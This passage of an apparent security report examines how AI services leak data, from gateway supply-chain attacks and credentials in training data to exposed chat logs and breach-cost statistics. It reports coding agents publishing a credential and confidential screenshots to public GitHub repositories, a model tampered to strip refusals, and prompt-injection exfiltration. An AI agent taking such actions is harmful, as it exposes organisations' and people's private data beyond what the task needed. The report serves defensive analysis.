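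A gateway is a particularly good target because it often holds an organisation's keys for all its model suppliers. In March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, the gateway software, on the public index of Python packages. The added code searched the computer for passwords, cloud keys and other credentials, and sent them to the attackers. LiteLLM's maker said that customers who used its official packaged version of the gateway were unaffected, because that version installed fixed releases of its components instead of the newest ones. Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity Monday*, list a LiteLLM supply-chain attack among the events of the weeks before 30 November, which would be a second attack.

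An insurer that had installed a malicious version could have reviewed all of its own assistant's code and found nothing wrong. An insurer should therefore pin the gateway to a specific release, delay routine updates for a few days unless they fix a dangerous flaw, and replace every key on the machine if a release turns out to be malicious. Deleting the software would not cancel keys the attackers had already copied.

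AI agents can also publish credentials by mistake. The inference provider Together AI had stored samples of customers' prompts in a private repository for software testing. One of its coding agents put a credential for that repository in a separate public one. Faisal's *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (2026) reports that an outsider used the credential to download the samples. The outsider then tested secrets found in them, according to TrustList's *Together AI says a leaked credential exposed stored prompt samples*.

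The samples came mainly from four days in June and July and included five decoy credentials that security researchers had planted. Together says it was authorised to collect the samples. Its mistake was to let the agent handle a credential that gave access to customers' prompts while the agent was writing public code, which hardly required that access.

### Working credentials in public training data

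Credentials also end up in training data, where a thief may not need to extract them from a model. Truffle Security, which sells software for finding leaked credentials, scanned every public dataset on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open AI models and data. The scan covered 187 million files totalling 7.6 petabytes (7.6 million gigabytes). *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets* (Ayrey, 2026), published in June, reports 221,303 different credentials that still worked, in 6,003 datasets.

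| Type of credential | Number that worked | What Truffle found |
|---|---|---|
| Database logins | 8,594 | 3.5 terabytes of data behind them |
| Google Cloud service keys | 8,557 | Access to 3,811 projects |
| Slack and Mailgun credentials | 5,885 | Many tied to named workplaces or mail domains |
| AWS keys | 3,343 | 907 could list stored files' locations |
| GitHub personal credentials | 349 | 223 could change code in their owners' repositories |
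| Docker Hub credentials | 318 | All could publish packaged software |

Many of these credentials give access to nothing valuable. Database names often suggested tutorials or hobby projects, and half of the MongoDB databases held less than about 2.8 megabytes. But one credential of another kind gave access to 393 gigabytes of personal data, which Truffle estimates covers 3.7% of the world's population, or roughly 300 million people. The scanners confirmed that credentials worked and measured how much data they gave access to, without opening the files. Their figures therefore show what a thief could have reached, but do not show whether anyone did.

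One AWS key belonged to a Brazilian lending company. Someone had pasted code containing it into a chatbot, and the conversation became part of a public research dataset that others copied about 18 times. Removing the conversation from one copy would barely help the company, but cancelling the key makes it useless in every copy, which can't be done with a leaked medical report.

### Keys that expire and open little

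Stolen credentials do less damage when they expire quickly and give access to little data. If the assistant's credential for the claims system lasts 15 minutes, a thief who finds it in a stolen log the next day can't use it. If it opens only the claim on the handler's screen, a thief who uses it before it expires gets only that claim. The insurer can also restrict a credential to certain network addresses, so that it doesn't work from a server the thief has rented.

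An attacker inside the assistant's software can get around all of these measures by working from an approved address and collecting each new credential as it arrives. Many connected applications also hold a longer-lasting credential that they exchange for short-lived ones. A thief who steals it can keep obtaining new credentials, so their short life offers little protection. The insurer therefore has to protect the service that issues credentials and, as David advises, should practise cutting off a supplier quickly.

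Credentials should not appear in prompts. The orchestrator can keep them and add the right one only when it calls a tool, so neither the model nor any company the prompt passes through receives it. This would have kept the keys Dragos planted as bait out of the prompt, but the medical report would still have been in it.

Agents should also have their own identities. If the insurer's mail agent, claims agent and coding agent share an account, an administrator cannot tell which one made a strange export, and cancelling the account stops all three. Separate identities also let the insurer apply least privilege to each agent. But ten agents with access to six systems each may need 60 credentials, which is too many to replace reliably by hand. Separate identities also don't prevent a prompt injection from making the claims agent send out a file, although they let the insurer trace the export to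 that agent.

### Canaries for the insurer

The insurer can copy Dragos's method by planting fake keys in some of its own prompts, though this only detects thieves who test the keys. Suppose staff send 40,000 prompts a day and the software adds a unique fake key to one in 1,000, or 40 keys a day. If a thief copies a full day's prompts and has an independent 5% chance of testing each key, the chance of at least one alarm is 1 − 0.95^40, or about 87%.

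Canaries are cheap and produce few false alarms, since nobody has an honest reason to use a fake key. They also work on servers. In *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys*, the security researcher hrbrmstr (2026) placed files of fake cloud credentials on decoy machines and caught a visitor who was collecting AI keys while posing as a web crawler for Grok. Raz, Putrevu and colleagues (2026) propose realistic documents with hidden identifiers, so that a file can be recognised when it reaches an AI service. This helps the insurer only if the service looks for the identifiers, which a dishonest reseller will not do. An alarm also comes after the theft, so the insurer can stop using a host but cannot recover the prompts.

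### Contracts and direct purchase

A contract can require the supplier to name its subprocessors (the other companies that handle the customer's data), announce any change in advance, and impose the same retention terms on each of them. The insurer can then check whether the supplier complies and claim damages if it doesn't. Such a contract would not have revealed the router that secretly forwarded traffic to a marketplace, because a supplier that hides a company from its customers will also leave it off the list. The contract also does little to help when an honest supplier suffers a breach.

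The insurer can test the list by sending requests that contain its own image links and seeing which systems fetch them, though this will miss any system that fetches nothing. Dragos also recommends choosing the hosts oneself, checking that the privacy settings change the route, and avoiding reseller marketplaces. Short of self-hosting, buying directly from the company that runs the model leaves the least exposure because it removes the intermediaries. It would not have protected Notion, whose transcripts leaked from a provider it used.

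After OpenRouter's announcement, Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax models, advised customers to treat any secret sent to those models as exposed. The insurer could change an exposed password, but would have to treat an exposed medical report as a possible breach of the claimant's privacy.

### Running the model at home

If the insurer runs an open model on its own machines, prompts can stay on its network, and it doesn't need to rely on another company's promise about data retention. The cheapest complete machine that Dragos lists is NVIDIA's DGX Spark, at $6,950. A small legal team could use one, but thousands of claims handlers would need far more hardware and engineers to maintain it. Dragos thinks that for most teams, self-hosting makes sense only for their most sensitive work.

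Self-hosting also makes the insurer responsible for flaws in the software. In November 2026, an intruder broke into the provider NEAR AI through a flaw in SGLang, a free program for running models. A company running the same version on a reachable server would have had the same weakness, perhaps with fewer people watching for an attack. Staff with access can still copy prompts, and an administrator can still leave a conversation database open to the internet. Some local software can also send prompts elsewhere. Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own computer, does this if the user chooses a cloud model.

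### Confidential computing

Confidential computing is meant to let a customer use someone else's machine without trusting its owner. The processor keeps a program's memory encrypted so that other software on the machine, including the operator's, cannot read it. The hardware also signs a certificate, called an attestation, that identifies the code that is running. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes how this works for AI. The customer's software checks the certificate against a published fingerprint of the code, then encrypts the prompt so that only the protected program can decrypt it. A reseller in between can pass on the encrypted prompt but cannot read it.

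This addresses much of what Dragos found, since a reseller's logs would contain only encrypted text. The insurer's own gateway could still check prompts for sensitive content before encrypting them. An attestation that covers the model can also reveal that the model has been replaced. In November 2026, an intruder at the provider Prime Intellect replaced a model with a copy altered to remove its refusals. On one test of 100 harmful requests, refusals fell from 98 to 1. The model's ordinary ability stayed the same, so most customers would not have noticed the change. Prime Intellect's *Notice regarding deepseek/deepseek-v4.1-flash, 8 to 10 November 2026* reports no evidence that prompts were recorded or left the system.

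However, an attestation identifies the code without proving that the code has no flaws. NEAR AI offers confidential computing, yet its *Security Incident Report* (2026) says the intruder who exploited SGLang could have observed customers' requests on one server, including those in confidential mode. The intruder also took chat histories, settings and logs from 18 agents on an older system without that protection.

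The hardware has weaknesses too. An attack called DDRop defeats the protection on Intel and AMD processors by replaying old encrypted data from memory, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026). The attacker needs control of the server and a device fitted to its memory. A remote thief will rarely manage that, but the server's operator could, and confidential computing is supposed to protect data from the operator. The insurer should therefore still choose a host it has reason to trust and remove the claimant's name from any prompt that doesn't need it.

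## Exposed conversations and personal records

Removing a claimant's name from a prompt does little to protect his privacy if the rest of the conversation identifies him. People describe their situation to a chatbot in more detail than they give a search engine, where they usually type only a few words. Over twenty messages, a man asking about back pain may mention his employer, his town, his medication and the date of his accident.

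AI services store uploaded files as well as conversations, and many keep memories, which can combine details from months of separate chats. An agent that operates a computer through its screen takes screenshots as it works, and these can capture anything on display, such as another customer's file. Many services keep conversations until the user deletes them, and some keep copies after that. When OpenAI released Operator, an early screen-operating agent, in January 2025, it said it might keep deleted screenshots for up to 90 days.

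Most known leaks of conversations and personal records came to light when a researcher found the data open and told the company. This proves exposure, meaning an outsider could have read the data, but not theft. A company's statement that it found no evidence of misuse may not prove much either, because the main cloud storage services log every download only if the customer turns this on. Better evidence of theft would be a log of a stranger copying the files, an offer to sell them, or someone's use of a password found in them. Privacy law can require a company to report an exposure even without evidence of theft.

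### Storage without a password

302.ai is an intermediary that gives customers access to models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews reported that anyone could read 17.6 million of 302.ai's files in a Microsoft Azure storage area. According to Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files, Including Private Chats* (2026), Cybernews thought the exposure was probably an accident.

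Images, video and audio took up nearly all of the 22.72 terabytes. The roughly 144,000 chat logs made up less than 1% of the files, but some contained dates of birth, contact details and home addresses that users had probably typed in themselves. Another 26,000 files were ZIP archives of conversation summaries, prompts, answers and attachments. One person may have hundreds of files, so the file counts don't measure how many people the leak affected.

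Some logs came from a sex-doll maker's customer-support chatbot. Its users had probably never heard of 302.ai and had no way to check how it stored their messages. The files went offline after Cybernews contacted the company, and the researchers found no evidence that criminals had downloaded them.

A similar mistake affected the Chinese AI company DeepSeek in January 2025, just as its chatbot became popular worldwide. The security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database that accepted commands from anyone on the internet without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including chat histories and secret keys, and an intruder could have read or changed the data. DeepSeek closed the database soon after Wiz reported it, but someone else may have found it first.

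### What internet scans can count

In September 2026, Paganini reported in *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* that Mysterium VPN researchers had found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints. Only 2% of them, or about 735, had an HTTP authentication gate, which makes a web server refuse requests without a valid credential.

The other 98% were not necessarily open to strangers. An application can show everyone a login page and check the password itself, or accept a connection and then require a key before it runs the model. A scan that looks only for a gate in front of the application would count both as unprotected. Some endpoints, such as one running a student's test model, may also hold nothing private. The figure is evidence of how many AI services outsiders can reach, but not of how many conversations they can read.

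Such counts also depend on what the scanner includes. Sabin (2026), in *Companies are building with AI*, reported that Censys, a company that scans the public internet, found that exposed AI infrastructure had grown by 63% in nine months. Censys counted 267,915 servers for July 2026, seven times the Mysterium figure, because it included gateways, document stores and automation tools as well as models. Hinton (2026), in *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers Run A Release With A Critical Flaw*, quotes Censys's caution that exposure alone does not prove a server is vulnerable or compromised.

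Censys found 113,926 servers running n8n, a program that connects AI models to services such as Slack and Google Drive and stores the credentials for them. It could read the software version on 89% of these servers, and 76% of those ran a version with at least one critical flaw. An attacker might get much more than conversations from these servers, which number about 77,000.

A scanner can also test whether a server responds. Intruder, a security company, sent "Hello" to exposed servers running models through Ollama. A reply proves that a stranger can use the model, but not that they can read other people's chats. Intruder also found more than 90 exposed systems, in government, finance and other sectors, where an outsider could have seen a chatbot's prompts and changed how it worked.

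Evidence of intrusion is rarer. According to Ransomfeed's *I server Ollama esposti mostrano segni di attività non autorizzate*, the security company Rapid7 found 7,675 exposed Ollama servers on 10 November 2026, and 4,209 of them had model names that it interpreted as traces of unauthorised activity. If Rapid7 is right, strangers had used more than half of the servers. The traces pointed to possible abuse of cloud credits rather than theft of conversations, so the strangers may have wanted free computing.

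### Logins that admit the wrong people

A login establishes who a user is. The software needs a separate check to determine which records that user may open, and developers often leave it out.

McDonald's restaurants used a Paradox.ai hiring chatbot that asked applicants for their contact details and availability. In June 2025, the researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry logged in to an old test account through a page for Paradox staff, using "123456" as both username and password. They then changed the applicant number in a request and received another person's record, because the software didn't check whether the account was allowed to see it.

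The applicant numbers ran to more than 64 million, which was the number of records exposed. This was reported in headlines as 64 million people affected, though some people had probably applied more than once. Paradox said that the researchers had viewed the details of five applicants and that nobody else had used the account. The company disabled the password within hours and fixed the second flaw by the next day.

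Bondu, which makes a talking AI toy, left a web portal open to anyone who logged in with a Gmail account. The OECD's *AI Toy Company Exposes 50,000 Children's Chat Logs Due to Security Flaw* (2026) reports that the portal exposed more than 50,000 of children's conversations, along with personal details, until the company fixed the flaw.

The chatbot app Chat & Ask AI had the same weakness on a much larger scale. Its developer, Codeway, stored users' data in Google's Firebase service. 404 Media's *Massive AI chat app leaked millions of users private conversations* explains that Firebase's default settings make it easy for an outsider to register as an "authenticated" user. A researcher who goes by Harry said he could access 300 million messages from more than 25 million users. He downloaded a sample of a million messages from 60,000 users.

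The files contained each user's complete chat history and the name they had given the chatbot. The messages included requests for help with suicide, according to Malwarebytes' *AI chat app leak exposes 300 million messages* (2026). Harry told Codeway on 20 January 2026, and it reportedly fixed the flaw in all its apps within hours. Hackread's *Firebase Misconfiguration Exposes 300M Messages From Chat & Ask AI Users* notes that the database may have been open for a long time, so others could have copied it. Harry then tested 200 iPhone apps and found the same flaw in 103.

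### Faults in the application

On 20 March 2023, some ChatGPT users saw the titles of other people's conversations in their own history. OpenAI's software fetched users' data over shared connections. If it cancelled a request at the wrong moment, the reply stayed in the connection, and the next person whose request used that connection could receive it. A bug in an open-source library caused the error, and a change to OpenAI's servers that morning made it much more frequent.

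Some users may also have seen the first message of a stranger's new conversation. The fault could have revealed the names, email addresses, billing addresses and last four payment card digits of 1.2% of the paying subscribers active during a nine-hour period. It showed private data to strangers without anyone having to steal it. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline, fixed the bug and added a check that the data belonged to the user who requested it.

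A flaw that OpenAI fixed in October 2026 was more dangerous because an attacker could have chosen the victims. In *Do the Math*, Goyal (2026) describes how researchers at the security company Parameter found it. ChatGPT can display a small web page inside a conversation and isolates the page's code from the user's account, but a component it loaded to draw graphs accepted messages from any page, including the isolated one. The researchers used this component to run their own code with a visitor's access and could put everything they needed into an ordinary shared conversation.

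Any signed-in user who opened the link could have lost control of their account. The researchers listed a test user's conversations, read one that the user had never shared, and sent its contents to an outside server. A strong password would not have prevented this, because the victim was already logged in.

Parameter reported the flaw on 18 October, and OpenAI raised its severity rating to critical on the 21st and fixed it on the 26th, according to InternetUA's *ChatGPT міг злити приватні чати через одне посилання* (2026). The researchers tested only their own accounts, so they exposed no real user's chats, but they can't rule out that someone else had found the flaw earlier. OpenAI paid them $5,000. Willison (2026), in *How We Took Over ChatGPT Accounts*, thought this was a bit low, and a criminal might well have offered more.

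### Publication by users and by agents

When a user shares a ChatGPT conversation, the service creates a web page that anyone with the link can read. In 2025 the sharing menu also had a checkbox to make the chat discoverable, and that July Fast Company found nearly 4,500 shared chats in Google's results. Many users had apparently ticked the box without realising that strangers might find their conversations through a search. OpenAI removed the option within a day or so and worked with search engines to take the pages out of their results.

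By then a researcher had copied nearly 100,000 of the conversations. In August 2025 Forbes reported that Google had also indexed more than 370,000 conversations with Grok, whose share button gave no warning that this could happen. Deleting a shared link stops new visitors but doesn't remove copies that others have already made.

AI app-building tools create a similar problem when employees publish internal apps on the open web. According to Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026), the security company Red Access found 380,000 publicly accessible apps and other items made with four such tools. About 5,000 (1.3%) contained sensitive corporate data. Many people publish apps for the public to use, so the 380,000 figure doesn't measure leaks.

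The same caution applies to the 35,578 apps made with Grok that the firm Claroc could open without a login. Radar Digital's *Grok* reports that some of them exposed medical records and passwords. SpaceXSI, the company behind Grok, took 24 of its own internal apps offline but disputed Claroc's conclusions about how apps become public.

AI agents have also published private material without anyone asking them to. In September 2026 the security company Glow reported finding more than 13,000 internal images from over 300 organisations on GitHub, where programmers store and review code. Glow's *PixelLeak* explains that the developers had asked coding agents to show colleagues a change to a screen. A person can attach screenshots to a private review in the browser, but the agents worked through a command line that had no way to do this, so they created public repositories and put the images there.

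Glow reproduced the behaviour with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the Opus 5 model. The agent reasoned that reviewers would see broken images if it stored the pictures in the private repository, so it created a public one. It did what the developer had asked, and nobody had told it that the pictures were confidential.

One manufacturer with more than 100,000 employees exposed a utility company's billing records in this way. At a software vendor, over a dozen agents adopted the workaround as routine within a week and uploaded more than a thousand screenshots and recordings, some showing features still months from release. Glow found evidence of exposure, not theft, but several of the repositories used the same easily searched label, so a competitor could have found them with little effort.

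In 93% of the cases, the images were in a repository under an employee's own username, where a check of the company's GitHub account would not find them. Glow began notifying the organisations on 9 September and advises companies to search the personal accounts of current and former developers. Scanners that look for leaked secrets usually read text, so they miss a password in a picture. A company can prevent new cases by giving its agents a private place to store screenshots and stopping them from creating public repositories.

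### Contractors who read conversations

*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), published by 404 Media that September, reports that OpenAI hires hundreds of contractors who read real ChatGPT conversations. A contractor reads a user's prompt, sometimes with the whole conversation, summarises what the user wants, and rates several possible answers. OpenAI uses the ratings to improve its models, for example by making them less likely to flatter users. This work is separate from the review of conversations in which someone may be planning to hurt other people.

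The contractors don't see usernames, but some prompts come with a summary of the user's memories, which may include where the person lives and what they have used ChatGPT for. OpenAI told Cox that it first runs conversations through its Privacy Filter, a model that detects and removes personal information. In its description of the filter, OpenAI says the model can miss uncommon identifiers and ambiguous references.

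Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models. This helps because people can judge whether an answer is kind or misleading better than an automatic score can. Human review is not a breach if users have agreed to it, but Cox found some users who evidently didn't expect it, because they asked ChatGPT to keep what they wrote private.

The reviewers are also insiders who could copy what they read. Cox saw several real prompts, so someone with access had shown users' text to an outsider, though Cox did not quote any of it. The insurer's assistant should not add to this material unless the insurer opts in to training. A claims handler's personal account might add to it, unless the handler has turned off training in the settings.

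### Topics from encrypted traffic

Someone who can't read an encrypted chatbot conversation may still be able to work out its subject. Chatbots usually send an answer a few tokens at a time, as the model generates it. Encryption hides the words, but an internet provider or anyone else who can watch the connection can still record the size of each packet and the time between packets.

In November 2025 Microsoft researchers published an attack of this kind called Whisper Leak. They asked 28 models about the legality of money laundering in 100 different ways, mixed these conversations with thousands on unrelated subjects, and trained a classifier on the packet sizes and timings. For many of the models, the classifier distinguished the money laundering conversations from the others almost perfectly.

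An observer would face a harder task, because few people ask about money laundering. If one conversation in 10,000 concerns the topic, even a false alarm rate of 0.1% would wrongly flag about ten conversations for every one on the topic. The researchers estimated that, for many models, a stricter threshold would eliminate false alarms but find only 5% to 20% of the conversations on the topic, which might still be enough for a government looking for dissidents.

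The attack reveals whether a conversation is about a topic the observer chose in advance, but not what anyone wrote. The researchers demonstrated it and reported no real victims. OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI responded by adding random text of varying length to each piece of the answer to disguise its size. A service can also send tokens in larger groups, which leaves fewer packets to measure, or send the whole answer at once, which makes users wait longer.

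### Storing less, and storing it apart

No single defence covers all of these exposures. The table assumes that each defence works as intended.

| Exposure | Deleting chats sooner | Encrypting chats with the customer's key | A separate store for each customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open storage | Fewer chats to copy | Copied files are unreadable | Only one customer's chats are open |
| Weak login or application fault | Fewer chats to copy | Little help | Helps if each login opens only one store |
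| Shared link or public screenshot | No help once someone has copied it | No help | No help |
| Contractors who review chats | Fewer chats to review | They need the customer's permission | Little help |
| Traffic analysis | No help | No help | No help |

Deleting chats sooner is the cheapest of these measures. If the insurer's staff send 40,000 prompts a day, a thief who copies the log once gets 1.2 million prompts when the insurer keeps them for 30 days, and 29.2 million when it keeps them for two years.

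Deleting logs after a few days does not stop a thief who keeps coming back. In 2025 Cybernews found an open log server belonging to Vyro AI, a maker of popular chatbot and image apps. Daily Security Review's *Popular AI Chatbots Leak Sensitive User Data from Unsecured Server* reports that it held only a few days of logs at a time. But search engines had indexed it as early as February, according to Today's General Counsel's *Chatbots Leak Data Through Unprotected Server*, so it may have been open for months. If a log holds three days of data, someone who copies it every three days can collect six months of data in about 60 visits. Short retention also doesn't help against thieves who copy prompts as they come in, as thieves probably did at the three inference providers in The Hacker News' report.

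Deletion also has to reach the backups. If the insurer deletes a conversation after 30 days but keeps each nightly backup for 90, the last copy disappears only after about 120 days. Engineers can't easily remove one conversation from a backup, because backups protect against ransomware only when nobody can alter them. Instead, they can keep a list containing only the numbers of deleted conversations, and delete those conversations again whenever they restore an old backup. A full deletion also covers the search index, the uploaded files and any memories the AI system saved from the conversation.

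If each claimant's conversations are encrypted with a separate key, destroying that key makes every copy unreadable at once, including those in backups. This works only if the backups don't also contain the key.

Azure encrypts stored files automatically, but it decrypts a file for anyone who has permission to download it, and in 302.ai's case everyone did. The application therefore has to encrypt each conversation itself before storing it. If the insurer holds the keys, the application must send a request to the insurer's key service each time it opens a conversation, so the insurer can see the requests and cut off a supplier it no longer trusts. But if the insurer loses its master key, it loses every conversation.

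Even then, the application has to decrypt a conversation to display it or send it to the model, so an attacker who exploited the shared-link flaw would have received readable text. Confidential computing reduces this exposure, and Miller notes that OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing such a system. Miller also reports that one of the three providers OpenRouter dropped that month apparently sold only confidential computing, so using the technology doesn't prove that a provider is safe.

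Separate storage limits how many customers one mistake can affect, but suppliers may reserve it for those who pay more. In 2024 the chatbot maker WotNot exposed 346,000 files, including identity documents and medical records. According to Malwarebytes' *AI chatbot provider exposes 346,000 customer files*, WotNot said it had changed a storage area's access rules for a particular use and failed to check the result. The customers affected were apparently on its free plan, while its enterprise customers had private systems. Before signing a contract, the insurer should ask whether it will get a private system.

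### Reasons to keep conversations

A court can order a company to keep chat logs that it had promised to delete. In May 2025 a US judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted themselves. The New York Times and other publishers were suing OpenAI over copyright and wanted evidence of answers that reproduced their articles. The order remained in force until 26 September. It did not cover business customers on the Enterprise plan or those with zero data retention.

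The publishers reasonably feared that evidence would disappear. But the order required OpenAI to store the private conversations of a vast number of people who had nothing to do with the case, and anyone who broke into its systems could have stolen them. The court later ordered OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. Preserving a random sample from the start, including deleted chats, would probably have served the publishers nearly as well with much less risk to everyone else.

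Monitoring for abuse creates a similar conflict. A provider that deletes every prompt immediately can't notice that someone has split a forbidden task into fifty harmless-looking requests over a month. The newer schemes from OpenAI and Anthropic keep the safety records in the customer's own storage, which preserves that history and gives the provider's staff less to read.

The insurer needs logs to investigate a handler who searches for famous claimants, but it does not have to keep all of them for the same length of time. It could keep the record of who opened which claim, and when, for a year and the full text of conversations for 30 days, because the access record reveals far less about the claimant's health. If an investigation or lawsuit begins, the insurer can preserve the relevant conversations and delete the rest on schedule.

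## How often these breaches happen and what they cost

To decide which defences to pay for first, the insurer would want to know how often each kind of leak happens and what it costs. The most widely quoted figures come from IBM's annual *Cost of a Data Breach Report*. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, does the interviews, and IBM sponsors the research and analyses and publishes the results. The latest edition (IBM, 2026) covers 602 organisations that suffered breaches between March 2025 and February 2026, at an average cost of $4.99 million.

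Of the organisations in IBM's study, 21% had a breach of an AI model or application, compared with 13% in the 2025 edition. Of those, 92% lacked proper access controls on their AI systems, compared with 97% a year earlier. The most expensive attacks on AI systems were model inversion, at an average of $6.07 million, and prompt injection, at $5.89 million. ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026) points out that IBM sells the identity, encryption and automation products that the findings favour.

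Breaches in which the attacker used AI, for example to impersonate someone with a deepfake, cost an average of $6 million. Some headlines, including one from Security Management, give this figure as the cost of the average breach. An attack that uses AI may not involve the victim's own AI systems.

### A sample made up of victims

Every organisation in IBM's study had a breach, so the 21% is the share of breaches that involved an AI system, not a company's chance of suffering one. A study like IBM's could report 21% whether breaches were rare or common. Suppose a country has 10,000 companies and 300 of them suffer a breach in a year. If 21% of those breaches involve an AI system, 63 companies are affected, or 0.6% of all companies in the country. If 3,000 companies suffer a breach, the same percentage gives 630 companies, or 6.3%.

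Ponemon doesn't choose the organisations at random either. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) explains that the sampling doesn't support margins of error and probably favours organisations with mature security programmes. Both limits also apply to the 2026 edition.

The study leaves out very small and very large breaches. The breaches in the 2026 edition ranged from 2,590 to 115,380 records, far fewer than the 64 million exposed through the McDonald's hiring chatbot. Multiplying the number of records by a cost per record doesn't give a reliable estimate for a breach that large. At the study's $192 per customer record, the McDonald's exposure would have cost $12.3 billion, which is implausible. IBM's 2025 report warns against this calculation.

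IBM's definition of a breach includes events that potentially put records at risk, whereas Verizon counts only confirmed disclosures. An open storage area that no stranger looked at could therefore count as a breach for IBM but not for Verizon.

The rise from 13% to 21% is uncertain because each edition studies a different group of organisations. In 2025, a further 8% were also unsure whether their breach involved an AI system. If all of those breaches did, the 2025 figure would also have been 21%. Some of the increase may have come from companies getting better at recognising AI incidents.

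### What the 43% for shadow AI measures

IBM's figure for shadow AI rose from 20% to 43% in a year, but press accounts differ on what it is a percentage of. Forkast (2026) describes it as a share of all security breaches, Cybersecurity Dive (2026) as a share of security incidents, and ComplexDiscovery as a share of the sample.

The 2025 report prints the question behind the earlier figure, which asked whether the organisation had experienced a security incident involving shadow AI. 20% said yes, 69% said no and 11% were unsure. The 43% is therefore almost certainly a share of the organisations studied, or about 259 of the 602. The confusion may have started with IBM, whose 2025 report also describes the 20% as a share of breaches.

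An organisation could report a shadow AI incident even if shadow AI had nothing to do with the breach that brought it into the study. The incident also may not have leaked any data. According to ComplexDiscovery, 49% of the shadow AI incidents caused data loss or compromise, which would be about 21% of the sample.

Breaches involving shadow AI cost an average of $5.39 million, up from $4.63 million in 2025, according to Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026). The newer figure is $400,000 above the 2026 average for all breaches, but unapproved tools may not explain the difference, because a company that doesn't know which AI tools its staff use probably has other gaps that make a breach expensive.

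### What the 92% can prove

The 92% alone doesn't show that missing access controls caused the breaches. Testing this requires the same figure for organisations that had no AI breach. IBM's published results don't give that figure directly, but they allow a rough estimate.

According to IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), 40% of the organisations studied, or about 241, used access controls on AI models and data. About 126 organisations had an AI breach, and roughly 10 of those had proper controls. Therefore, about 231 of the other 476 organisations had controls. This means 92% of the organisations with an AI breach lacked proper controls, compared with about half of those without a breach.

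This is a large difference, though the two questions may not have used the same standard. A security manager who has just dealt with a breach is more likely to judge the old controls inadequate. Companies that restrict access to their AI are also likely to be careful in other ways. But some organisations without an AI breach may have had no AI system to protect, which would make the true gap among AI users wider than the estimate. The insurer still has good reason to restrict access, but it can't read the 92% as the share of AI breaches that controls would have prevented.

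### Prices based on a few dozen companies

The average costs for particular attacks come from far fewer than 602 organisations. In 2025, 24% of the organisations with an AI incident reported model inversion and 17% reported prompt injection. If those shares held in 2026, the $6.07 million average for model inversion comes from about 30 organisations and the $5.89 million average for prompt injection from about 21.

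With so few cases, the mix of countries alone could explain the higher cost. The average breach in the United States cost $11.5 million. If 18 of 21 breaches cost the global average of $4.99 million and the other three cost the American average, the group's average would be $5.92 million, slightly more than IBM's figure for prompt injection. IBM also publishes national results from small groups, such as an average for the Benelux countries based on 34 organisations.

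Few respondents could probably recognise an inversion attack, because the victim's logs show only queries. Proving the attack would usually require both the attacker's reconstruction and the original training records. Yet respondents to the 2025 survey named inversion more often than prompt injection. They included chief executives and financial controllers as well as security staff.

If a company's chatbot showed one customer another customer's file, an executive might choose "model inversion" from the list, even though the file came from the retrieval store. The answers are therefore better evidence that AI systems disclosed data than that anyone used model inversion.

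Joos (2026), in *IBM finds 92% of companies hit by AI security breaches lacked basic access controls*, reports an average cost of $5.33 million for incidents involving AI and $4.70 million for the rest. These figures match the overall average of $4.99 million only if about 46% of the breaches involved AI. That is far more than the 21% with a breach of an AI model or application. The $5.33 million therefore probably includes shadow AI as well, which makes it a poor estimate of what an attack on the insurer's assistant would cost.

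### What a typical incident costs

Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* suggests that most incidents cost far less than IBM's average. It uses about 70,000 US cyber insurance claims for incidents between January 2019 and October 2025. About 38,000 of those claims led to a recorded payment. Among the paid claims, half of the losses were under $83,000, one in ten exceeded $920,000, and one in 40 exceeded $5 million, which is roughly IBM's average.

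Much of the gap comes from the choice between an average and a median. If 99 companies lose $83,000 each and one loses $100 million, the median is $83,000 but the average is about $1.08 million. Verizon chooses not to publish the average of its claims, though it says it would be in the millions.

The two studies also measure different losses. IBM includes lost customers and damaged reputation, which interviewees have to estimate. Verizon adds the policy's deductible to the insured loss but leaves out losses the policy didn't cover, so its figures per incident are probably too low. It also drops claims with no payout, which raises the median. The claims cover cyber incidents of every kind, including ransomware and email fraud, so they don't isolate the cost of a leak through an AI assistant.

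Losses depend heavily on company size. For businesses with annual revenue above $250 million, the median loss was about $283,000, and one claim in 40 exceeded $22 million. Our hypothetical insurer, with 10,000 staff, would probably belong in this group. It should expect most incidents to cost far less than IBM's average, but make sure it could survive one that costs several times that average.

CyberAcuView, an organisation founded by cyber insurers, supplied the insurance claims. Insurers gain when companies buy more cover, and Verizon sells security services. But insurers depend on accurate records of what they pay, so these figures are harder to inflate than an executive's estimate.

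### How breaches usually begin

Verizon's main breach study is a better guide to the routes attackers use. The 2026 edition covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries. Excluding staff errors and misuse, 31% began with an exploited software flaw, 16% with phishing and 13% with stolen or guessed credentials. Third parties such as suppliers were involved in 48% of all breaches, an increase of 60% from the previous edition. These categories overlap, since an attacker may use a stolen password to enter through a supplier.

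Verizon counted 1,300 confirmed breaches in finance and insurance. Of these, 22% began with software flaws, 20% with phishing and 15% with credential abuse. 34% involved a third party.

Verizon has no separate headline category for attacks on AI systems. If a thief used stolen credentials to take files from an AI supplier, Verizon could record the breach under both credentials and third parties. Its data comes from organisations such as forensic firms, police forces and insurers, so it covers breaches that somebody thought worth investigating or reporting.

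IBM found similar causes for AI breaches. Compromised interfaces, applications or plug-ins accounted for 27%, and cloud misconfigurations for another 27%. Connected applications are the best-documented route into AI systems, but breaches through them cost an average of $4.37 million, the lowest figure among the AI incident types that ComplexDiscovery lists from IBM's data.

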